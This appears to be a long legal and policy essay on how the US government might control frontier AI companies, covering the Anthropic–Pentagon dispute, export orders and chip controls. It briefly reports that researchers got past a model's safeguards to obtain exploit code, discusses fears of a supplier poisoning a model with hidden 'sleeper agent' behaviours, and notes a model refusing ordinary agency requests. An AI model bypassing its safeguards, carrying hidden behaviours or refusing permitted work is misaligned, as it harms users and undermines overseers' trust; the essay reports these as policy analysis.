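The Court limited that reasoning in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A price-support programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, as much as 47% in one year, and the Court held that this was a taking. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government could not treat the right to sell raisins as a special benefit, because "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." A court might have to decide whether a frontier model is more like a dangerous pesticide or more like raisins.

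*Horne* would also matter to the Sanders bill. Congress can tax without compensating the taxpayer, so the bill's supporters would insist that the transfer of shares is a tax. Opponents would probably call it a taking labelled as a tax. They could also argue that the transfer is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

### The president and the steel mills

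A president who was willing to pay would still need legal authority. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to seize most of the country's steel mills. A strike was due to begin within hours, and Truman feared it would cut off military supplies. Daily work hardly changed because the same managers ran the mills on the government's behalf. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (the Steel Seizure case). Justice Black's opinion held that the president's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power for labour disputes in 1947.

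Lawyers now rely more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants.

An executive order to take over OpenAI would be legally weak under Jackson's test. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally allowed the president to requisition property for defence, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, and a court could treat the lapse as a refusal to grant it. A real emergency might make judges more reluctant to block the order, though the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War.

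A president can legally take over an industry of any size if a statute authorises it. In December 1917 Woodrow Wilson took control of most of the country's railways under a wartime law passed the year before, and the government gave them back in 1920. After the takeover, Congress set the owners' compensation at their average operating income over three earlier years. That formula would not suit AI companies, because most of their value lies in profits that investors expect them to make later.

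### For and against a takeover

Torenberg (2026) uses a hypothetical to argue for state authority in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay he wrote for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He imagines that a private company has built the atomic bomb in 1945 and that President Truman wants to buy two. Oppenheimer, who speaks for the company, offers only a bomb that disarms itself over populated areas, while the company keeps an arsenal without that restriction. Torenberg admits that the right answer is not obvious, but he thinks that anyone who treats a superweapon as "an ordinary issue of private property" is confused, and that critics of the government must explain why somebody else deserves the power.

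Torenberg's story is a strong argument against a company that wants a permanent veto over national defence. It is a weaker argument for state ownership of AI companies, which Torenberg does not propose. In the story, Truman could confiscate the bombs and leave the restaurants open, but the same model weights that help an army also help a student with an essay. To take the weapon, the state would have to take the consumer business too, or at least a copy of the weights it depends on. The argument also assumes, as Torenberg acknowledges, that AI is as powerful as Anthropic's leaders believe.

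Opponents of a takeover argue that the government could buy a laboratory but lose its researchers, because the Thirteenth Amendment bars it from forcing them to work. A state that ran ChatGPT would also hold the private conversations of about a billion people and decide what the chatbot tells them about politics. American courts could apply constitutional limits on censorship and searches to a state-owned company, but many foreign customers would leave anyway. According to the Cairo Review, even partial American control would make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad. A single state owner might also abuse its monopoly, which is why Hadshar and Davidson prefer several companies.

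These objections would be much weaker if one company gained sole control of a system that could defeat an army. Since nobody knows whether that will happen, a standby power like section 108 makes more sense than a takeover now, provided that Congress, not the president alone, declares the emergency.

### What might trigger a takeover in Washington or Beijing

The Cairo Review identifies four developments that could push Washington into its third stage or beyond:

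- A model crosses a widely recognised threshold of danger, for instance in hacking, biology or automated AI research, especially if its own developer admits that a general release would be unsafe.
- Officials learn too late about an important training run or a jump in ability, or cannot evaluate it independently.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand guaranteed access.
- A foreign shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, appears to threaten the American lead.

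According to the essay, the main risk in the United States is that companies will keep too much freedom until a crisis forces the government to intervene hastily and on improvised legal grounds. Truman intervened in this way when he seized the steel mills.

Beijing has more power over its companies and so less need to own them. It can already direct them through licensing, data rules, government purchasing, access to computing power and the Communist Party's presence inside firms. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and lists five conditions that might lead to harsher control. A company might become indispensable and resist guidance. One of its models might cause a serious security or political incident. War or a crisis over Taiwan might break out, or sanctions might threaten China's access to chips. The United States might cross a dangerous threshold while China still relied on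 private firms with other priorities. Or Chinese laboratories might move too much of their computing abroad, beyond the state's control.

Even then, the essay predicts tighter licensing and compulsory government access before any formal seizure. Chinese laboratories also need talented engineers, paying customers and freedom to experiment. A company that lost its best researchers to a state takeover could fall behind no matter how many chips the government gave it.

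## Military use: can a company set conditions on the state?

In early 2026, the US government tried to change the rules of Anthropic, an AI company it did not own, mainly by using its power as a customer through the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since 2025. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

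### A contract dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department had special versions called Claude Gov. The terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting AI select and attack targets without human control. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce these terms. The department did not object to the terms at first, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

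In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered similar wording in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

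The word "lawful" would have left the department broad discretion. In early 2026 no federal statute banned autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive, which it can rewrite, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Federal agencies had also bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could search such data on millions of people at once.

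On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

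On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department. Hegseth then wrote that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He added that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here", but no deal followed. OpenAI separately agreed to supply the department, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

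### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might allow someone to spy on or sabotage its systems. The department used two statutes against Anthropic. One of them, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military computer systems, even as a subcontractor. Before doing so, he must consult procurement officials, then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress.

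This power is much narrower than the boycott Hegseth announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that military contractors could still use Claude in their other work. The designation did not even stop them from using Claude as a general tool to write software for a national security system, though the Department of War could forbid that separately.

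The other statute, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from a 2018 procurement law and gives a similar power to the head of any federal agency. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to reply, but in an urgent case the agency can act first.

Under either statute, officials can only keep a company's product out of their systems, not order the company to change it, so the pressure comes from lost business. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they remained fully in force, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026.

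### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, in different courts because the statutes require it.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
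| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |

In California, the government's justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence contradicted him, because a Claude model does not change once the military has installed it, and Anthropic cannot access it. The department must test and approve any new version before it replaces the installed one.

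Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version of its model. Judge Lin answered that many suppliers could do that, and that only Anthropic's questions and public criticism set it apart. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 is about covert sabotage, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms.

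The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to block uses the department considered authorised, as reported by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. In April, the same court had refused to suspend the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

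Katsas's fear has some technical basis, because a model can have a hidden behaviour, like those in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, that the department's tests might miss. But a model from OpenAI or Google could have one too. If arguing about contract terms is enough to make a supplier a risk, an official can exclude almost any supplier that disagrees with him. Anthropic makes this complaint in its petition for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

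The designation under the 2018 law remains in force while the full D.C. Circuit considers Anthropic's 13 October petition. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling is not secure either, since *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. For now, Anthropic has won its free speech argument in one court, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its systems.

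### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth never carried out his other threat. The Defense Production Act is a more forceful tool than a designation because it can make a company accept business it does not want. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it every few years. Three of its powers could reach an AI company:

- Priority orders: The government can place an order that a capable company must normally accept and fill before its other orders. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The Act protects the company from lawsuits by customers who have to wait.
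- Allocation: The president can direct materials, services and facilities to national defence, for instance by reserving capacity in a data centre. Before controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market.
- Information: Officials can demand reports and subpoena records. Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on this power.

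It is unclear whether a priority order could override Anthropic's two prohibitions. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The government would argue that it wanted the same Claude that Anthropic already sold, only with a few lines removed from the contract, while Anthropic would argue that those lines were part of its regular terms.

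The government would have a weaker case if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. Anthropic could argue that the retrained model was a new product, and perhaps that the order compelled speech. The closest precedent is from March 2020, when Trump used the Act to direct General Motors to accept orders for ventilators, which it did not normally make. But the company had already started work on them with a specialist firm, so the precedent does not settle whether the Act can force a company to make a new product.

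Compulsion would also make the department depend on unwilling engineers to train a model for war, while claiming that their company might sabotage it. Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since the Defense Production Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger. They are not strictly contradictory, because an army can need a product and distrust its maker. Michael's friendly email the day after the designation is better evidence that the department did not really expect sabotage.

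### Warheads and models

Companies that build nuclear weapons can set commercial conditions but have no say in how the weapons are used. Honeywell runs the government's plant in Kansas City that makes most of the non-nuclear parts, and Lockheed Martin builds the Trident missiles that submarines carry. DuPont built Hanford and ran it during the war for a fee of one dollar. It set conditions on money and liability and insisted on leaving after the war, when General Electric took over, but it set no conditions on the use of the bomb.

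The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons dates from 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Truman forbade further atomic attacks without his express approval. An aide carrying the war plans always accompanies the president. To order an attack, the president contacts a military command centre, proves his identity with a code and chooses a plan, and the military sends the order to the crews. The order does not need approval from Congress or the Secretary of Defense, though officers have a duty to refuse a clearly illegal order. In 1962 the Kennedy administration began fitting coded locks to weapons in Europe so that nobody could arm them without authorisation. These locks are a technical limit on use, but they enforce the president's decisions rather than conditions set by the manufacturer.

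How closely an AI model resembles a delivered warhead depends on where it runs. When a customer uses Claude over the internet, the supplier can monitor requests and cut off access. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some requests from the agency's staff until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A Claude Gov model on military systems is much more like a warhead, because Anthropic cannot alter or switch off the fixed copy it has handed over.

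But the armed forces will soon want a better model, and Anthropic can refuse to supply it. Warheads need continuing service too. Contractors have to replenish their tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because half of it decays in about 12 years. Ownership is the more important difference. The government owns the weapons plants and the material, so it can replace a contractor that leaves, as it did at Hanford. Anthropic owns Claude's weights and training methods, so if it left, the department would have to buy a different model.

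### Who should set the limits

The government's argument is that the president is elected and Amodei is not. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

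Thayer's distinction is reasonable, and some conditions would be unworkable in combat. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a prohibition. No commander should have to do that. But the democratic argument shows that Anthropic should not direct military operations, not that it must sell or that the government may punish it for declining.

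Other companies have refused to sell for particular purposes. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon turned to other contractors. The same year, Nevada bought a sedative made by Alvogen to use in an execution, against the company's wishes. Alvogen sued, and a judge halted the execution.

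Patel's point that the government can buy from a competitor applies here, since Hegseth himself said that the department had many other suppliers.

A third position is that the limits belong in statute, whichever side is right about this contract. A statute would bind every supplier and every administration, while a contract binds only one supplier, and a new Secretary or chief executive may want different terms. Congress took a small step in its defence law of December 2024, which included a statement of policy, with no penalty attached, that AI should not weaken the principle that humans carry out the president's nuclear decisions.

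A statute on secret military work would be hard to enforce. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. Anthropic's contract would not have solved this problem, because Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude. Inspectors and congressional committees with access to classified records could check much more.

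Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* also argues for law over company goodwill, but starts from the government's dependence on Anthropic. In April 2026, weeks after Hegseth tried to cut the company off, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic alone decided to restrict access to it. The government, which had declined to regulate the strongest AI companies, needed the help of one it was openly in dispute with.

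The military also depended on Anthropic's models. It used Claude in the January raid in Venezuela and in the war with Iran, according to TechSpot, and other agencies continued to use the company's models. Even when Trump ordered the military to stop using them, he gave it six months to do so and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help.

Just Security proposes giving regulators the power to pause the release of a dangerous model. That would give the government more control over Anthropic's products, but the armed forces would depend on them just as much. To reduce that dependence, the Pentagon needs other suppliers that it has already tested. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked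 the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that in March the Pentagon had allowed 180 days to remove Claude, but by late August it planned to finish on 30 September. Replacing one AI supplier was therefore expected to take nearly seven months, even with several rivals keen to take over.

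## Controlling secrets, materials and exports

A government can let private companies keep a dangerous technology and still decide who else may have it. US nuclear law does this by restricting information, counting fissile material and licensing exports. The equivalent controls on AI are newer and less complete. Congress has passed no secrecy law for AI, but chip exports to many countries require a licence. For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department also applied export law to two of Anthropic's models.

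### Restricted Data

Most government secrets are classified by an official who judges that releasing them would damage national security. Nuclear weapons information is secret without any such decision. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which now covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has released it. On the government's reading, this includes a new bomb design that a private physicist writes down at home. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data in order to injure the United States can go to prison for life, and the government can ask a court to stop a publication in advance.

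Private nuclear power would have been impossible if officials had kept all reactor data secret. The AEC released much of it in the 1950s and gave companies access to more under permits. It was stricter about ideas with military uses, even when private money had paid for the research. In 1969 a Michigan company, KMS Industries, began work on producing fusion energy with lasers, which involves some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb. The AEC treated the work as Restricted Data and let KMS continue only under its secrecy rules.

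The best-known court test came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article on the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, wrote it after working out the design from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes an industrial base, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He blocked publication in March, reasoning that wrongly curtailing the magazine's freedom to publish was a lesser risk than wrongly allowing an article that might contribute to a nuclear war.

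The secret got out while the magazine was appealing. Officials had mistakenly declassified reports with similar details, and a researcher found them on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same design. The government dropped the case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they are conceived.

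### A similar rule for weights and methods

Model weights would be the easier part of AI to make secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already guard their best weights, so a legal duty to do so would mostly add government standards and criminal penalties. Applying the full Restricted Data rule to weights would go much further. Every engineer who handled them would need a security clearance, which many foreign researchers could not get. Publishing the weights of a powerful American model would become a crime.

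Congress would also have to specify which weights the law covered. The law defines Restricted Data by subject, and a scientist usually knows whether a calculation is about a bomb. The danger of a general-purpose model depends on what it can do, which its developer learns by testing it. A model might therefore become a state secret months after its release, when someone discovered that it could help design a virus.

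Research methods would be much harder to control. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017, and Chinese laboratories publish a good deal of their own work. A secrecy rule for methods would stop outside scientists from checking companies' safety claims, and it could violate the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use code to exchange ideas. People don't read model weights to learn ideas, so a secrecy rule for weights would probably have a better chance in court than a ban on research papers.

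### The June 2026 export order

Export law already treats some conversations as exports, and the Commerce Department relied on this when it acted against Anthropic. On 9 June 2026, the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

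Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company, who said the first call contained no details, just a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter barred it from letting any foreign national use either model without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. It also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

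Two weeks later, on 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic, but only for Mythos 5. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that this allowed Anthropic to give the model to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. OpenAI also gave a new model only a limited release that day.

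On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

### Why use inside the United States can be an export

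Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS can tell a company in an "is informed" letter that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public notice or consultation.

BIS also enforces a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule exists because people can carry knowledge home. It applies to any "release" of technology or source code, so the legality of the June order depends largely on whether letting someone use a model counts as releasing it.

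Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that such an order might control:

| Object of control | People affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Foreign employees who can reach them | Customers never receive the weights, so their use would continue |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | A total ban makes sense only if the model's filters do not work |
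| Any use of the model | All foreign users | BIS has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

Lutnick's letter took the broadest approach. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no code or technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

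The Commerce Department's best reply is that a rival who collects enough of Fable 5's answers can train a model to imitate it, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with recovering a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. A skilled person can do this slowly and imperfectly, yet the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes object code. The legal comparison is good, but it may understate the practical problem, since Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories of distilling its models.

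The letter's legal grounds were also narrower than the order. One was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation about military intelligence services in a few countries, including China and Russia, which does not obviously justify cutting off a Canadian law firm or an engineer in London. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

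Egan wrote *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* for Just Security before the letter became public. He finds nothing new in the use of "is informed" letters, which the department had often sent to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. But he questions the breadth of this one, which covered every foreign national in the world, and why it singled out Anthropic when other companies had comparable models. Some observers suspected a connection with the Pentagon dispute. Egan thinks the department could end the speculation by publicly explaining what threat it had in mind and what steps would remove it. But he adds that without wider safety rules for AI, private orders to one company at a time may be the only tool the department has.

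### Who was right about Fable 5

Rozenshtein relays the administration's account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. By that account, a partner trusted by both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail badly enough to make it a working cyberweapon, and the government imposed the order only after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. An official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had destroyed trust. Anthropic's side denied refusing to fix anything.

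Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, foreign hackers could get elsewhere everything the order kept from them. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

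The government still had a case for acting quickly, because officials who hear on a Friday that a new model's safeguards have a flaw cannot know by evening whether it is minor. That uncertainty supports a short pause while experts examine the evidence, but the case for a pause weakens with each week that passes. Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

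None of the published settlement terms concerned nationality. The order was formally an export control, but it worked first as a product recall and then as leverage in negotiations. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei openly recommended this use of export law in October. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, think export rules are the wrong tool because they were "designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties", while an AI model continually generates new answers for unknown users. Anthropic does not object to the government blocking unsafe releases, but wants a statute that sets out a transparent process for doing so.

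### Counting plutonium

Getting the material for a nuclear weapon was always a bigger barrier than secrecy. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired young physicists with no access to classified designs and asked them to design a nuclear weapon from public sources. By 1967 they had a credible design, but they had no plutonium and no way to get it from public sources.

A plant that handles plutonium therefore keeps accounts, much as a bank does. At the end of each period it measures what it has and compares this with what it ought to have:

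Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 300 kg left. If its staff find only 290 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for, which may be due to theft, a leak or a measurement error.

The IAEA judges how serious a shortage of nuclear material is by using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

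A measurement error of 1% on the plant's 8,000 kg a year would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If 80 kg is the typical error (the standard deviation), an inspector who wanted a 95% chance of noticing a theft, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, could rely on the accounts only for thefts of at least 3.3 times that amount. That is around 263 kg, enough for 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Real plants measure more accurately than this and take stock more often, but large ones still need cameras, seals and guards as well as bookkeeping. By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, most of it dust that had stuck to the equipment.

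### Turning a compute threshold into chips

A compute threshold looks abstract until someone converts it into hardware. Take a threshold of 10^26 operations, and assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

With servers and cooling, 29,000 such chips might draw 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A government can find a building that draws that much power. A group with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to do the same training.

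Chip accounting can also tolerate mistakes that would be disastrous with plutonium. If an inspector of this data centre miscounted by 1%, the 290 missing chips would take 27 years to reach the threshold. This margin for error shrinks as companies grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1,743,000 H100s in December 2025. Together, those chips could reach the threshold in about 40 hours, and 1% of them could reach it in five and a half months.

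A count of chips is much harder to interpret than a store of plutonium, because the same chips can train models or answer customers. To find out what the chips were doing, an inspector would also need the company's records of its computing jobs, or a device that reliably recorded them.

### The rules on exporting chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply these chips to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to remind exporters of this requirement on 31 May 2026 because it had stopped enforcing a separate rule, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a year earlier. That rule would have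 controlled chip exports worldwide and the export of some model weights.

The Trump administration also opened a legal route for exporting certain advanced chips to China, under conditions set by a rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. Nuclear export law has nothing like the first condition, which ties the volume a company may sell to a rival state to the volume it sells at home.

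These rules had a large gap until November 2026. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, because BIS did not count the rental as an export. On 16 November BIS issued a rule to close the gap. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to a company with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule avoids the legal problem of the Anthropic order because the export that needs a licence is a physical shipment of chips.

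Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The limit is strict by the standard of the earlier calculation, because 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

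The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### The Nvidia hearings

On 1 December 2026, two House committees questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, under oath for 11 hours, in a week when Congress was asking how many chips had already got past export controls. Huang admitted that some of Nvidia's chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). Members of both parties want to see what the government told Nvidia about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce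 Department's letters. The committees then released a 253-page record of the interview. By their count, Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times (EconoTimes, *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End*, 2026).

Lawmakers accused Huang of "willful blindness" (Schifrin, 2026, *'Willful blindness'*). The accusation matters legally as well as politically because export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and let officials infer that awareness when a person deliberately avoids the facts. A seller who ignored warnings could therefore be liable without having seen a chip in China. Huang's answers do not prove that this happened, and the letters would be better evidence than his memory.

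Huang testified again on 3 December, before the Senate Banking Committee. Senators wanted to know above all how the chips were diverted and how many. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) examines the questions that remain open. The number matters because a few hundred smuggled chips would be useful for research, while 29,000 in one place could train a model at the 10^26 threshold. A nuclear regulator looking for missing plutonium could start from its records, but the United States has no comparable running account of where exported chips are.

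### Finding a chip after it has been sold

One way to build such an account is to make chips report their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to do this and sellers to report any diversion they learn of.

The method engineers discuss most relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signals covered at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. A few trusted computers in Singapore could confirm that a chip was not in Beijing without learning its exact address.

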